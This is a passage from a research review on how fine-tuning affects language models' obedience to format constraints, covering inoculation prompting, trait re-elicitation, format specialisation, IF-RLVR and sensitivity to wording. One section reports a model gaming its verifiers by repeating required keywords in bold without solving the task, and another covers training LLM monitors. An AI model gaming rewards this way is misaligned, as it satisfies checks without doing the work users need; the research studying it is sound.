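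A difference between the prompts may explain the two results. Each programming prompt also told the model to write a Python function and return only the code, and the answers did both, so the model saw one ignored request alongside two that were followed. The Reddit prompts contained a single instruction and then the post. When that instruction said to write a mean reply and the reply was polite, half of the prompt's only instruction was ignored.

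The requests also had different effects before training. The untrained model never cheated when asked to, so training could not make it less obedient to that request, and the equation predicts no change. Requests for rude replies did affect the untrained model, so training on polite replies had to counteract that effect. The amount of training may also have mattered. The programming runs took about 50 to 200 steps, while the toxic version of the Reddit data had 24,000 pairs.

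The replies alone can't have caused the Reddit model's drop, because the comparison model trained on the same ones. The inoculation request may have taught the model that it needn't obey prompts. But the model may instead have just learned less about following instructions, because a pre-trained model is still learning to follow them during this kind of SFT. Without the request, every Reddit example shows a simple instruction and a reply that follows it, and adding the request makes the examples worse at teaching this. The repeated request may also have tied some of what the model learned to that particular sentence.

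Training on the same replies with different instructions would help to separate these explanations:

| Instruction before each post | What a lower IFEval score would suggest |
|---|---|
| "Write a civil reply", which the replies obey | Any fixed request does harm |
| "Write a rude reply", which they ignore | The mismatch does harm, if the civil request does not |
| An irrelevant fact | Losing a useful instruction, or repeating any fixed text, does harm |

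The test should also start from a model that already follows instructions, because other models have no established habit of following them to lose. Scoring each constraint separately would help distinguish general disobedience from a habit picked up from forum replies. General disobedience should lower scores on JSON, keywords and letter case alike, while a habit from forum replies might affect only length and layout.

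Experiments whose prompts match their answers have not found a comparable loss. Tan and colleagues report that models inoculated against broad misbehaviour followed instructions about as well as models trained on the same data without inoculation. Dymkiewicz and colleagues found no clear difference on IFEval between ordinary SFT and their own method, which keeps prompts and answers matched. These results support the idea that a mismatch between prompt and answer does more damage than an unusual but truthful prompt. The support is weak, though, because only one of the two mismatched data sets lowered the score. HiR avoids the risk because its shortened prompts match their answers.

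### Behaviour tied to the training prompt

A model can also learn to show a trait only when the prompt resembles the training prompt, which researchers call conditionalisation. This makes inoculation results hard to interpret, because the prompts used in training and testing always differ. If the opening line disappears in a test, the model may have barely learned to write it, or may have learned to write it only when the prompt includes the training instruction. A format the developer wants to keep can also become tied to the training prompt in this way.

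Grant and colleagues found that an arbitrary cue could not account for most of the protection in their experiments, because training with random sentences or neutral instructions left at least 95% of the malice on average. But the system prompt used in testing still mattered. Their inoculated model scored 31.6 for malice with the standing system prompt from training and only 1.2 with the model's default one, so a developer who tested only with the default would have thought the trait was gone. The same change lowered the score of the model trained without inoculation by just 6.7 points, from about 92.

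In *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026), the possible triggers for the unwanted trait included prompts that negated the inoculation request, such as "You are not a malicious, evil assistant", and prompts that copied its sentence structure or shared its keywords. None of these prompts asked for the trait, but it returned under such prompts after inoculation in the three experiments designed to study this effect.

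Capital letters can return in a similar way. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 models on capitalised answers in French, German, Italian or Spanish. Every training example included the instruction "You always capitalize your responses." They then tried 20 system prompts on 400 chat questions and counted an answer as capitalised if at least 80% of its words were in capitals. Some prompts asked the model to sound like a town crier, a royal herald or an emergency alert system, without mentioning capitals. Others asked for normal sentence case or told it not to use uppercase.

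The capitals came back more often when the model's internal activity just before it began to answer was closer to the activity produced by the inoculated training examples. The rank correlation was 0.90 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.92 for the 14-billion-parameter one. Similarity between the texts of the prompts did not predict how often the capitals returned, with correlations of −0.24 and −0.19. This makes sense because "Do not write in uppercase" is close in subject to the training instruction but asks for the opposite.

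The correlation doesn't prove that the internal similarity causes the capitals. Emergency alerts often use capitals, so the model could partly be imitating the genre. For a strict format, though, the failure matters more than its cause. A developer could test an inoculated model on hundreds of normal prompts, find no unwanted capitals, and then deploy it with a system prompt about public announcements that brings them back.

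### Remedies

One possible remedy is to vary the wording of the request so that the model can't tie everything it learns to a single sentence. Grant and colleagues tried this with the malicious answers in capitals, where the capitals stand for a format that the developer wants to keep. They prepared between one and ten requests for malice and chose one at random for each training example.

| Different requests in training | Malice score after training | Capitals after training |
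|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 2.1 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 32.7 | 50.1% |
| 5 | 61.5 | 82.2% |
| 10 | 81.4 | 97.3% |
| No added request | 93.2 | 98.5% |

Using a wider variety of requests restored the capitalisation, but also the malice. With ten requests, the model learned the format almost completely and had little protection left. The length of training also mattered. With three requests, the model learned only 9% as much capitalisation as the unprotected model after one pass through the data, but about half as much after three passes.

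Dymkiewicz and colleagues had more success by adding the request to only some of the examples. Their method, stratified inoculation prompting, needs a small set of clean answers that show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. In the main version, 5% of the distinct examples were clean, and the researchers repeated them until they filled a quarter of the training set. The flawed answers all had the inoculation request. The clean ones had a mixture of other prompts:

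- ordinary instructions to be a helpful assistant
- irrelevant statements
- requests for the opposite of the unwanted trait
- an explicit instruction not to follow the inoculation request

In the cycling example, lists with an opening line would have a prompt that asks for one, and lists without one would have an ordinary prompt or one that forbids it. All the lists would have exactly five bullets. The model can then learn that the opening line depends on the prompt but the number of bullets does not.

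In all six experiments, the stratified method reduced the unwanted trait more than ordinary inoculation did under prompts that didn't ask for it, and on average it kept more of the wanted trait. Repeating the clean answers explains part of the gain, but the contrast between prompts also helped. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues repeated the clean answers just as often but gave every example the inoculation request, the results were worse. Contrast between prompts also helped when Zheng and colleagues compared full and shortened prompts for the same answer.

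Sorting flawed answers under ordinary prompts by mistake brought the unwanted trait back. Sorting clean answers under the inoculation request did little to weaken the protection, but these are the same mismatched replacements that made the model less obedient to the request. Code can sort answers in a strict format, so a developer should be able to avoid most mistakes of either kind.

Riché and colleagues remove the request from the prompt altogether. They use low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights that can be trained while the original model stays fixed. The procedure has three steps:

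1. Train an adapter on data that show only the unwanted trait.
2. Attach it, keep it fixed, and train a second adapter on the main data.
3. Remove the first adapter and deploy the model with the second.

The first adapter makes the unwanted trait likely during training, as the inoculation request would. The prompts are unchanged, so they contain no request for the answers to contradict and no special sentence for the model to associate with the trait.

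An adapter can also supply a trait that the model can't produce on request. In one experiment, the training answers were in French, encrypted with a cipher that shifted each letter by an amount depending on its position in the word. The model could not write in this cipher when asked, so an inoculation request failed to stop it from learning the cipher. With adapters, the model learned to write French without reliably learning the encryption. Adapters could therefore be useful for output formats that are hard to describe in a sentence.

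The basic version of the method produced no new triggers in the three experiments that tested for them, but it kept less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting did. Two versions with adjustable adapters kept more of it but allowed some triggers to return. The adapter versions had the best average results over nine experiments, but the uncertainty was too wide to show a clear advantage over the best alternative. The wanted traits closest to format constraints were writing in capitals and writing in French, so the experiments don't show whether an exact count or a JSON layout would survive.

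Wichers and colleagues suggest a simpler precaution, which is to mix general instruction-following data into the training data. In preliminary tests on the programming and Reddit data, inoculation seemed to protect less as training went on, possibly because the training overrode the model's original understanding of the request. The added data is meant to preserve that understanding. If the Reddit model's lower IFEval score came from too little practice in following instructions, the same data might also improve that score, but they did not test this.

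## When does a trained format spread to prompts that did not ask for it?

Inoculation prompting is meant to stop an unwanted trait from spreading beyond the training prompts. A model can also over-generalise a format that the developer wants, even if every training answer follows its prompt. The evidence comes from training on a single narrow format, from reinforcement learning on constraints, and from habits that models pick up in general training. None of these experiments varied how loose the training prompts were, so they give only indirect evidence about loosening.

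### Format specialisation

Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Stage LLM Fine-Tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, trained mT5 XXL, a pre-trained model with 13 billion parameters, only to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every training answer was "True" or "False". They then gave the model trivia questions, each preceded by a worked example showing the expected kind of answer. After 300 training steps, 90% of its trivia answers were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, it answered more than 99% of requests to translate English into German with one of those two words. Wang, Si and colleagues call this format specialisation.

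When all the answers look alike, the format is much easier to learn than the task. Suppose the untrained model gives "True" and "False" a probability of 0.5% each, and each is correct half the time:

| What the model has learned | Probability of the correct answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.005 | 5.3 |
| To answer "True" or "False" at random | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| The task | 1 | 0 |

Learning to answer with "True" or "False" removes 87% of the loss. The model can learn this format without using the content of the sentences, and every training example pushes it toward the same two words. To remove the rest of the loss, the model must learn which word goes with which sentence, and some examples push it toward "True" while others push it toward "False".

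Wang, Si and colleagues tested this explanation by shuffling the labels, which kept the format but broke the link between question and answer. They compared the gradients, the directions in which training changes the model's weights, on the real and shuffled data. At the start of training, the gradients were almost identical (cosine similarity of about 1), so the model was mostly learning the format. By step 400, the similarity had dropped to around 0.2.

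Their remedy, ProMoT, trains in two stages:

1. Freeze the model and train a soft prompt, a short series of numerical vectors placed before the input.
2. Freeze the soft prompt, leave it in place, and train the model itself.

The soft prompt learns the format first because the format is easiest to learn, and the soft prompt is too small to learn the whole task well. In the second stage, the model already answers "True" or "False", so its own weights are under little pressure to learn the format. The developer then removes the soft prompt for any task that needs a different format. Inoculation prompting relies on similar logic, but it uses a request in words instead of a soft prompt, and targets an unwanted trait instead of a format.

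Models trained with ProMoT did about as well on the trained task as models trained the ordinary way, and they lost much less ability on other tasks. In one example, the task was to summarise a report on a motor race, and the original model named the wrong race. After ordinary training it answered "True", while after ProMoT it correctly wrote that Lewis Hamilton had won the Italian Grand Prix.

These results show that matched training pairs can do damage when all the answers share a format. But mT5 had no instruction training, so it started with only a weak tendency to follow prompts.

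### Applying a rule too widely, or ignoring a new one

Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, studied a similar problem in more recent models. They trained Qwen3 models to classify conversations with a single token, for example by answering whether the user was seeking help with a cyberattack. They found two kinds of failure:

- **Overflowing:** the model applied the trained rule too widely. When asked only about cyberattacks, it also flagged conversations about chemical weapons or misinformation.
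- **Sticking:** the model ignored a changed prompt when the conversation looked familiar. When asked whether the user was French, it kept saying yes to the harmful conversations it knew from training, although it had answered correctly before training.

These failures concern a classification rule, but a format could fail in the same ways. A model might put five bullets in every list, whatever the subject, or it might write five bullets only when a prompt about cycling asks for a paragraph. A developer who tested the model only on subjects unrelated to cycling would miss the second failure. Martin and Roger's other experiments did not show sticking, because the test data differed enough from the training data.

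Training on general instructions afterwards largely corrected both failures and only slightly reduced performance on the trained classification. The order can matter. When 3,000 classification examples were combined with 200,000 general instructions, each classification example contributed one token to the loss, while the average instruction answer contributed about 4,000. Shuffling the two together left the classification training with little effect, but its benefits survived when it came first. Giving the classification examples more weight also worked. Any strict format with very short answers, such as one-word labels, could face the same problem.

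Unlike mT5, the Qwen3 models did not start giving one-token answers to everything. Qwen3-8B still reasoned before classifying when Martin and Roger asked it to, and its chance of ranking a positive case above a negative one rose from 0.84 to 0.94. Qwen3 already had instruction training, the training prompts stated the expected answer format, and the researchers trained a small adapter instead of all the weights. Any of these differences could explain why the format did not spread.

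### Habits from general training

General training also repeats some formats far more often than others. Advice, for example, usually comes as a list. In *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), the researchers identified common conventions in SFT data and wrote prompts that reverse them. The benchmark has 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese. Judging models score the answers, with 98% accuracy against human experts. The table summarises the English scores of 22 models:

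| Type of instruction | What the prompt contains | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question correction | A flawed question, such as one whose options are all wrong | 5.9 | 32.2 | 65.9 |
| Counter-conventional formatting | A ban on the usual layout | 16.0 | 43.8 | 72.7 |
| Instructional induction | A problem that invites a familiar but unsuitable method | 38.1 | 52.4 | 70.6 |
| Intentional textual flaws | A request for deliberate typing errors | 14.0 | 58.5 | 88.4 |
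| Mid-turn instruction modification | An instruction that changes partway through | 39.5 | 61.4 | 84.6 |
| Deliberately incorrect answers | A request to get some answers wrong | 0.0 | 65.1 | 93.9 |
| Counterfactual answering | A request for an answer contrary to fact | 45.7 | 73.5 | 85.2 |
| Code without comments | A ban on comments in code | 61.8 | 79.7 | 86.2 |

Models did worst on question correction. One question asks how many televisions two workshops make in 20 days if one makes 36 a day and the other makes 40. The correct answer is 1,520, but the options run from 1,516 to 1,519. A good response points this out instead of choosing an option. Half the models scored below 30 on this type of question.

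Counter-conventional formatting is the closest to strict formats. One prompt asks for ten pieces of advice on building a good physique, without separate paragraphs, numbers or bullets. Reasoning seemed to help here, as the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 57.9 and the version without reasoning scored 21.7. But on question correction, the reasoning version scored 5.9 and the other scored 34.8, so reasoning doesn't overcome all of a model's habits.

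Low scores on this benchmark don't prove that habit caused the failures. Getting exactly five of ten answers wrong, for instance, also requires counting and planning. The benchmark rests on the assumption that all models have the same habits.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReFormBench*, instead measured each model's own defaults. They recorded the format of its answers to 910 questions that did not specify one, noting features such as headings, lists and closing offers of help. They then added format constraints to the same questions, three per prompt, and noted whether each constraint went against the model's default. They compared the two kinds of constraint in Qwen3.6-27B:

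| Constraints in the prompt | Met, when against the default | Met, when in line with the default |
|---|---|---|
| One | 86.8% | 91.3% |
| Three | 84.1% | 87.3% |

This model scored three to five points lower when asked to go against its default, a much smaller drop than the Inverse IFEval scores might suggest. Habit may not explain the whole drop, since a feature that a model rarely uses may also be harder to produce.

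Consistency was a bigger problem. Gao and colleagues counted a correction as successful only if the model made it in every version of the prompt that required it. Kimi K3, the best of ten models, did this for 80.2% of single constraints but only 50.0% of sets of three. The researchers deliberately kept the harder prompts, so the figures would probably be higher in ordinary use.

A general reminder, without any training, raised the share of prompts that Qwen3.5-9B satisfied in full from 52.8% to 65.2%. The reminder was to identify the constraints, plan a minimal structure, leave out unrequested content and check the answer.

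### Meeting the constraints and neglecting the task

IF-RLVR can make a model so obedient to constraints that it neglects the task. In an extreme example from Pyatkin and colleagues, the prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. It also required at least 972 words, six highlighted sections, the word "interview" at least five times and four other keywords. The trained model just repeated the keywords in bold, over and over. This kind of answer could earn a high reward because the verifiers checked the words and highlighting but not the solution to the problem.

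The training also worsened answers to ordinary requests. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judging model compares answers to general prompts, Tülu-3-8B-DPO fell from 33.5 to 21.3 after IF-RLVR. Its scores on knowledge and mathematics tests fell much less, from 68.7 to 66.4 on MMLU and from 84.3 to 83.2 on GSM8K. The model had apparently kept most of its knowledge but was giving less useful answers. The AlpacaEval score does not show why, and the researchers did not count how often answers used formats nobody had requested.

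To correct this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model that scores general answer quality. If *V* is the verifier's reward and *S* is the quality score, the final reward is:

- *V* + 1, if *V* > 0 and *S* > 7
- *V* − 0.5, if *V* > 0 and *S* ≤ 7
- *V*, if *V* ≤ 0

The threshold of 7 is close to the reward model's average score. The mixed reward restored most of the lost quality but gave up much of the gain in obedience:

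| Benchmark | Before IF-RLVR | Verifier reward only | Mixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |

The formula may explain part of this loss. Suppose *V* is the number of constraints met, as in the basic IF-RLVR recipe. For the cycling prompt, five short but useless bullets get 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, while six short, helpful bullets get 2 + 1 = 3, so the answer with the wrong count scores higher. An all-or-nothing verifier would avoid this by giving the useless five-bullet answer 0.5, the helpful six-bullet answer 0, and a helpful five-bullet answer 2. Pyatkin and colleagues did not test that version. They also trained the mixed-reward model for only 1,100 steps, with half the usual number of answers per prompt, so shorter training may account for some of the difference.

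### Training on maths and constraints in both orders

Wei and colleagues' maths training raised average success on IFEval and IFBench but reduced the share of prompts solved at least once in 32 tries.

Training can raise a model's average success rate while making it less likely to solve some prompts even once in many tries. Suppose a model succeeds on 60% of tries at one prompt and 5% at another, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0.5%. Average success rises from 32.5% to about 48%, but the chance of solving the second prompt at least once in 32 tries falls from 81% to 15%.

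This matters for later training because GRPO can't reinforce a success the model never samples. A developer who looked only at average success would think that maths training had prepared the model well for format training, and would miss that some formats had become harder to teach.

Training on IFTrain's constraints led the model to begin its answers to maths problems more and more often with a result instead of a step-by-step solution, although the problems did not ask for direct answers. The share of AIME competition problems it solved at least once fell for every number of tries from 4 to 32.

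One likely reason is that the constraint verifiers did not reward showing the working, while every extra sentence was another chance to break a rule. Goldstein and colleagues trained on the same constraints and saw answers become much shorter. Wei and colleagues did not test this explanation.

They then continued training the constraint-trained model on mathematics. The table shows how its training prompts changed over 20 steps:

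| Result over repeated tries | Start of maths training | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Never correct | 65.6% | 50.8% |
| Sometimes correct | 33.6% | 1.6% |
| Always correct | About 1% | 47.7% |

The model improved quickly, but almost no prompts still produced the mix of successes and failures that GRPO learns from. Step-by-step openings did not recover either.

When constraint training followed maths training instead, the model lost much of its improvement in maths. A penalty for drifting from the earlier model could protect that improvement, but only if it was strong enough to also limit progress on constraints.

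### Why the first tokens matter

Wei and colleagues gave the original and trained models the same partial answers and compared their next-token probabilities. For both models, both kinds of training and all three benchmarks, the difference was largest at the first token of the answer. On AIME, the difference at that token was 10 to 107 times as large as in the body of the answer.

After maths training, the most likely first token on AIME was "Alright" or "To", which usually led into a worked solution. After constraint training, it was "Answer", which the two original models had given average probabilities of 1.9% and 0.4%.

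The first token of an answer influences the rest. A model that begins with "Answer" tends to state a result before doing any working. To test the effect of the opening, Wei and colleagues forced the constraint-trained models to begin step by step, without changing their weights. Both models then solved more problems at least once in 32 tries. This means they still had some of the ability they seemed to have lost, but rarely began their answers in a way that used it.

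The opposite test gave less clear results. Forcing the original models to open with a direct answer hurt Qwen3-8B-Base but had a neutral or positive effect on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

Strict formats are vulnerable at the same point. If the cycling list must have no introduction, a small increase in the probability of starting with "Sure" can make many more answers fail.

Wei and colleagues also tried to protect step-by-step openings by training on 50 correct maths solutions before the constraint training. In the most successful version, the share of AIME answers with direct openings was only 3.3% after 70 steps of constraint training, but it reached 100% by step 100.

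### Correct and obedient in the same answer

A model can get better at solving maths problems and at following constraints without often doing both in the same answer. Wei and colleagues measured this with two benchmarks, MathIF and ReasonIF. MathIF combines maths problems with format constraints on the response. *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (2026) describes its problems as ranging from school mathematics to olympiad questions. ReasonIF places the constraints on the model's reasoning instead.

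The table shows results for separate runs of Qwen3-8B-Base. The last column is the product of the two individual rates, which is the share expected if correctness and obedience were independent.

| Benchmark and training | Correct | Obedient | Both | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathIF, none | 35.9% | 25.0% | 9.4% | 9.0% |
| MathIF, maths | 47.2% | 25.3% | 11.8% | 11.9% |
| MathIF, constraints | 37.7% | 43.1% | 14.8% | 16.2% |
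| ReasonIF, none | 46.7% | 23.9% | 10.9% | 11.2% |
| ReasonIF, maths | 52.2% | 23.5% | 12.6% | 12.3% |
| ReasonIF, constraints | 43.8% | 39.1% | 17.1% | 17.1% |

Constraint training raised obedience by 18 points on MathIF, but the share of answers that were both correct and obedient rose by only 5. Most of this gap arises because more than half the answers were still wrong. The observed rates are close to what they would be if obedience and correctness were independent, so there is little sign that obeying a constraint makes an answer less likely to be correct.

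Correctness also held up better than might be expected from the AIME results. After constraint training, it rose slightly on MathIF and fell by about three points on ReasonIF. These two benchmarks measure average success rather than the chance of at least one success, and they include easier problems.

### Unrequested Markdown

Markdown is a plain-text notation for formatting such as headings, bullets and bold text. Chat applications usually display it properly, but a program that expects plain text may show stray asterisks and hash signs. Many models use Markdown by default, even for simple questions.

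The habit of using Markdown starts before instruction training. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, found 28 Markdown features in ten samples from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Preference training may strengthen the habit. According to *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), the models that score answers during this training may favour lists even where prose would suit the content better, possibly because the answers human annotators preferred contained more lists.

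A preference for Markdown in the data doesn't always make the trained model use more of it. In the data that *BA-DPO* (2026) examined, annotators favoured Markdown and longer answers about equally, by odds of roughly 2.7 to 1. DPO made answers 96 tokens longer but barely changed how often they used Markdown. Suppressing one habit can apparently strengthen another. A variant of DPO that strongly discouraged length produced much shorter answers, but 70% of them used Markdown, more than after ordinary DPO.

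Most models can stop using Markdown when told to. Freeburg asked twelve models for essays on ten everyday topics, with and without an instruction to write only in prose. With the instruction, eleven models used no headings, bullets, bold text or numbered lists, and Claude Haiku 3.5 used very few. Inverse IFEval uses different tasks, which may explain why its formatting scores are low. People normally write essays in prose, whereas a request for ten separate pieces of advice suggests a list.

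In *FMBench*, Wang, Zhou and Ding (2026) studied Markdown that the prompt does request. Their models had to rearrange documents into a specified Markdown structure without changing the content. Training hardly affected the structure scores. Qwen3-8B's score went from 0.9700 to 0.9708. But the score compares summaries of the output and a reference document, so it could miss a broken table or an extra bullet. Wang, Zhou and Ding warn that too much reward for structure could produce template-like answers that omit or distort content. The keyword-only answer to the flower shop problem is an extreme case of this.

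According to OpenAI's guide for GPT-5, quoted in the forum post *FYI*, the model does not use Markdown by default when other software calls it, because that software may be unable to display it. Developers who want Markdown must ask for it in the prompt. If the model later reverts to its default, Dartmouth's *Tips for Using the GPT-5 Family of Models* quotes OpenAI's advice to repeat the instruction every three to five user messages.

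Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends describing the desired format, such as flowing paragraphs, instead of forbidding Markdown. It also suggests removing Markdown from the prompt, since the model may copy the prompt's style. A longer sample instruction allows lists only for truly separate items or when the user asks for one. But an instruction that corrects one model's habit can overcorrect in its successor. Anthropic warns that Claude Fable 5.1 already uses less formatting than earlier models, so the sample instruction can remove structure that the content needs. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* similarly advises developers to reconsider old instructions to "be concise", because GPT-6.2 Astra is more concise by default than its predecessors.

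## Does format obedience survive a change in wording, conversation or setting?

A model may obey "exactly five bullets" in the wording used in training, yet fail when a user rephrases the instruction, adds another request or gave the instruction six messages earlier. This failure to generalise matters for loosened prompts because casual training prompts differ from rigid specifications in their wording as well as in what they demand. Most of the experiments change only the test prompts, so they measure how fragile obedience is without identifying the cause.

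### Cousin prompts

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, built IFEval++, an extended version of IFEval. For each of the 541 original prompts, a language model wrote nine "cousin prompts", close relatives that a reliable model should handle equally well. There are three of each type:

- Rephrasing changes the wording but not the requirement.
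- Distractor addition attaches a compatible extra constraint, such as a blank line between paragraphs, which the verifier ignores.
- Reconfiguration changes the constraint's details, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". If the constraint has nothing to adjust, as with JSON output, the task changes instead.

A checking model with access to the verifier's code then screened out faulty prompts. In a test, it caught 2,997 of 3,000 deliberately flawed prompts.

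The measure, reliable@k, is 1 if the model passes all *k* prompts in a group and 0 otherwise. Dong and colleagues tested 20 proprietary and 26 open models with strict scoring. The table shows the percentage of groups passed by the best and worst model of each kind. In each of the three middle columns, a group contains the original prompt and three cousin prompts.

| Model | Original only | With rephrasings | With distractors | With reconfigurations | All ten |
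|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 86.5 | 88.7 | 78.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 71.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6 | 48.4 | 41.0 | 37.8 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0 | 41.4 | 33.3 | 34.2 | 22.2 |

The last column shows how often a model passed all ten prompts in a group, and ten chances to fail will lower any imperfect model's score. If GPT-5 passed each prompt 95.9% of the time and its failures were independent, it would pass all ten in only 66% of groups. It did better because its failures tended to occur in the same groups. Still, testing a single wording overstates GPT-5's reliability, since it failed the original prompt in 4% of groups but at least one of the ten prompts in 22%.

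Rephrasing hurt performance the least in all four models. Unlike an extra constraint or a new number, it doesn't change what the model has to write.

In a pilot experiment with Qwen3-8B, Dong and colleagues took 48 IFEval prompts with a word limit and varied the number from 50 to 800 in steps of ten. Changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could make the model fail on many prompts. Any answer that met the first limit would also have met the second, so the model failed because it wrote a different, longer answer. Prompts that asked for "around" a number of words were even more sensitive to such changes.

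Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B were also poor at predicting these failures. Their confidence ratings, given before answering, separated successes from failures barely better than chance. A simple classifier using the models' internal activity did better, ranking a success above a failure about 76% of the time.

### The same count in different words

By October 2026, changes in wording still affected newer models, especially when they had to produce exact counts. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 100 short requests. Each answer had to contain exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Only the sentence stating the count was reworded, while the request, the number and the verifier stayed the same. The table gives averages for 11 models, excluding two Gemini models whose saved outputs scored near the minimum.

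| Instruction | Exact hits |
|---|---|
| "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words." | 50.1% |
| "Answer using exactly N words." | 49.5% |
| "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words." | 46.9% |
| "Never use more or fewer than N words." | 40.8% |
| "Do not use more or fewer than N words." | 39.0% |
| "Your answer should have no length other than N words." | 36.9% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N." | 28.9% |
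| "Use no word count except N." | 18.7% |

"Do not fail to" did as well as the plain instruction, so negative wording can't be the whole explanation. The position of the number seems to matter too. In a separate comparison of nine models, the plain instruction scored 54.9%, a longer positive version 48.2%, and a positive version with the number at the end of the sentence 36.7%.

Ambiguity doesn't explain the low scores either. All five annotators agreed that "no length other than N words" requires exactly N words, but models obeyed it 12 points less often than the plain instruction. Wording also changed the models' ranking. Claude Opus 4.8 came first with the plain instruction but fifth with "Use no word count except N." GPT-5.5 ran with its reasoning turned off, and a model that can count the words in a draft before answering might be less sensitive to wording.

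Zhan and colleagues repeated the test with other requirements on six models:

| Requirement | Positive wording | "Do not" wording | "Avoid" wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| A keyword exactly once | 77.4% | 55.3% | 44.3% |
| Between 8 and 12 words | 89.4% | 85.8% | 80.6% |
| JSON with only the requested keys | 13.1% | 16.1% | 20.6% |

With "avoid" wording, models usually failed the keyword test by leaving the keyword out, so the instruction may have made them less likely to use it. Wording affected compliance with the range of 8 to 12 words much less than compliance with the exact count. A developer who compares wordings with a tolerant verifier could therefore miss most of the effect on a strict format.

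JSON showed the opposite pattern, with the positive wording scoring lowest. Nearly all the failures were outputs that a program could not parse. Valid JSON would fail this check if it were wrapped in a Markdown code block, so the low scores need not mean that the models wrote faulty JSON. But the reversal rules out a recommendation to phrase every constraint positively.

### Does varied wording in training help?

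Training on many wordings is an obvious remedy. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to give the same answer however a question was worded. They used 11 classification data sets with 4 to 15 prompt templates each. For each question, the method finds the answer that most templates produce and trains the model to give it under all of them. It also moves the model's probabilities under templates where it is less confident toward those under templates where it is confident. The method doesn't need correct answers, so it can also reinforce a wrong answer that most templates produce.

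Their measure of agreement is the chance that two randomly chosen templates lead to the same answer. If *V* is the number of templates and nᵢ is the number that lead to answer *i*:

agreement = [n₁(n₁ − 1) + n₂(n₂ − 1) + …] / [V(V − 1)]

For example, if eight of ten templates lead to "yes" and two to "no", agreement is (56 + 2) / 90, or about 0.64. Training raised agreement by 11.6 percentage points on average.

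Hejabi and colleagues also held out five templates in each of four data sets. Training on other templates improved both accuracy and agreement on the held-out ones. On three of the data sets, they compared training on five templates with training on ten. Using ten helped on two and slightly hurt on the third. Training on all fifteen templates improved results on the third, but those fifteen included the five test templates.

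These results concern the task answer, not its format. The researchers compared the probabilities of a fixed list of labels, so the model could not add an introduction or break a layout. A model could choose "yes" under every template and still sometimes write "Yes, it does" for a program that accepts only "yes".

An earlier experiment measured a format directly. Jie, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt-Based Length Controlled Generation with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a GPT model with 124 million parameters to summarise news articles at a requested length. They used 70% of their prompt templates in training and the rest only in testing. The table gives the average distance from the permitted length, in tokens:

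| Limits in the prompts | Before reinforcement learning | After, familiar templates | After, new templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Equal to" only | 11.6 | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| Four kinds of limit | 14.7 | 8.9 | 9.6 |

About 95% of the improvement carried over to new templates in the first case and 88% in the second. But an average miss of eight tokens is far from exact, so the experiment shows only that approximate length control can survive rewording.

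Jie and colleagues also trained a small classifier to extract the minimum and maximum length from each request. It was right every time, even with new templates. Finding the number in an unfamiliar sentence was therefore easy, and most of the remaining error probably came from failing to write to the right length. The newer results on exact counts fit this explanation less well, because a clear instruction with an obvious number still lowered obedience.

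Merging models may also help, without training on new wordings. *RAIN-Merging* (2026) combines a reasoning model with an instruction-tuned one. The reasoning model alone lost accuracy on paraphrased IFEval prompts, while the merged model scored slightly higher on them than on the original prompts (a ratio of 1.01).

### Training on single messages and conversations

A format rule can also arrive in a later message. IFBench has a multi-turn version in which the user makes a request, receives an answer and then asks for a rewrite that meets a constraint. Pyatkin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with IF-RLVR on single-turn prompts, on multi-turn prompts or on a mixture:

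| Training data | IFBench constraints, single-turn | IFBench constraints, multi-turn | IFEval constraints, single-turn | IFEval constraints, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | 45.9 | 71.7 | 89.1 | 85.2 |
| Multi-turn | 34.7 | 68.6 | 81.5 | 90.2 |
| Mixture | 54.8 | 72.9 | 86.6 | 89.5 |

Before training, the model scored 31.3 on single-turn IFBench. Single-turn practice raised that score by 14.6 points, and multi-turn practice raised it by only 3.4. In conversation, multi-turn practice gave the best results only on IFEval's constraints, which were among the training constraints. On IFBench's untrained constraints, the model trained on single turns scored three points higher in conversation. For the base version of the same model, the two kinds of training tied at 50.0.

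The mixture gave the best results on untrained constraints in both settings, but it lowered the single-turn IFEval score by 2.5 points. Training on varied prompt forms may have kept the model's obedience from depending on one arrangement of task and constraint. This explanation is tentative because it rests on one set of runs.

Models score higher on IFBench constraints in the multi-turn setup than in the single-turn one, probably because they already have an answer to edit and the last message contains only the constraint. The constraint also comes right before the rewrite, so this setup doesn't test whether a model can keep following a rule over a long conversation.

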